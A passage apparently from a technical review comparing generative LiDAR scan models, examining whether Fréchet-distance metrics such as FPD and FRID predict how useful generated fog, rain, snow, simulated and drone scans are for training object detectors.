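In fog, WeatherGen had lower Fréchet distances than R2DM, but its scans were less useful for training. On wet ground, Text2LiDAR's FPVD was more than nine times as high as R2DM's, yet its scans were just as useful for training. Liu, Yang and colleagues give one result per generator without error bars, so differences of a point or less may be due to chance. Even so, with such a large gap in FPVD, Text2LiDAR's scans should have been less useful than R2DM's if FPVD predicted usefulness.

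Xiang and colleagues ran a similar test, generating scans from the labels of SynLiDAR, a set of simulated street scans. LiDM's scans lowered the overlap from 60.3% to 59.7%, and SG-LDM's raised it to 62.1%, in line with the Fréchet distances. But the original simulated scans raised it slightly more, to 62.5%.

In the most direct test, Wu and colleagues replaced 256 of the 3,469 clear-weather scans used to train PointPillars, a detector of cars, cyclists and pedestrians, with bad-weather scans that they had generated using WeatherGen and labelled by hand. They tested the detector on real fog, snow and rain, and compared the results with those from older physical simulators of each type of weather. WeatherGen's scans had a better FPD than the simulators' in all three cases, and the detector generally did better too. But the size of the improvement in FPD did not match the size of the improvement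 in detection. In fog, WeatherGen's FPD was less than 2% lower than the simulator's, but car detection improved by 6.2 points. In rain, FPD was 71% lower and car detection improved by 1.8 points. In heavy snow, FPD was 44% lower and car detection was 1.4 points worse.

*LiDARCrafter* (2025) reports FRD and FPD, and also runs a pretrained detector on the generated scans to measure how confidently it finds the objects. This can reveal malformed cars that an average over a whole scene would hide, though a detector may also accept a car that no laser scanner would record in that form.

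Scans with a high distance can still be useful. Drone scans scored worst of the eight sets on all four distances, and Liu, Yang and colleagues attribute the high values for drone and robot scans to feature networks trained on scans from cars. This explanation fits the drone better than the robot, because R2DM's FRID was lower for the robot than for the car. When the team added OmniLiDAR's drone scans to all the real ones, the share of vehicles found by the detector PV-RCNN rose from 29% to 50%. An existing detector had labelled the generated scans, so some of the gain may have come from its labels.
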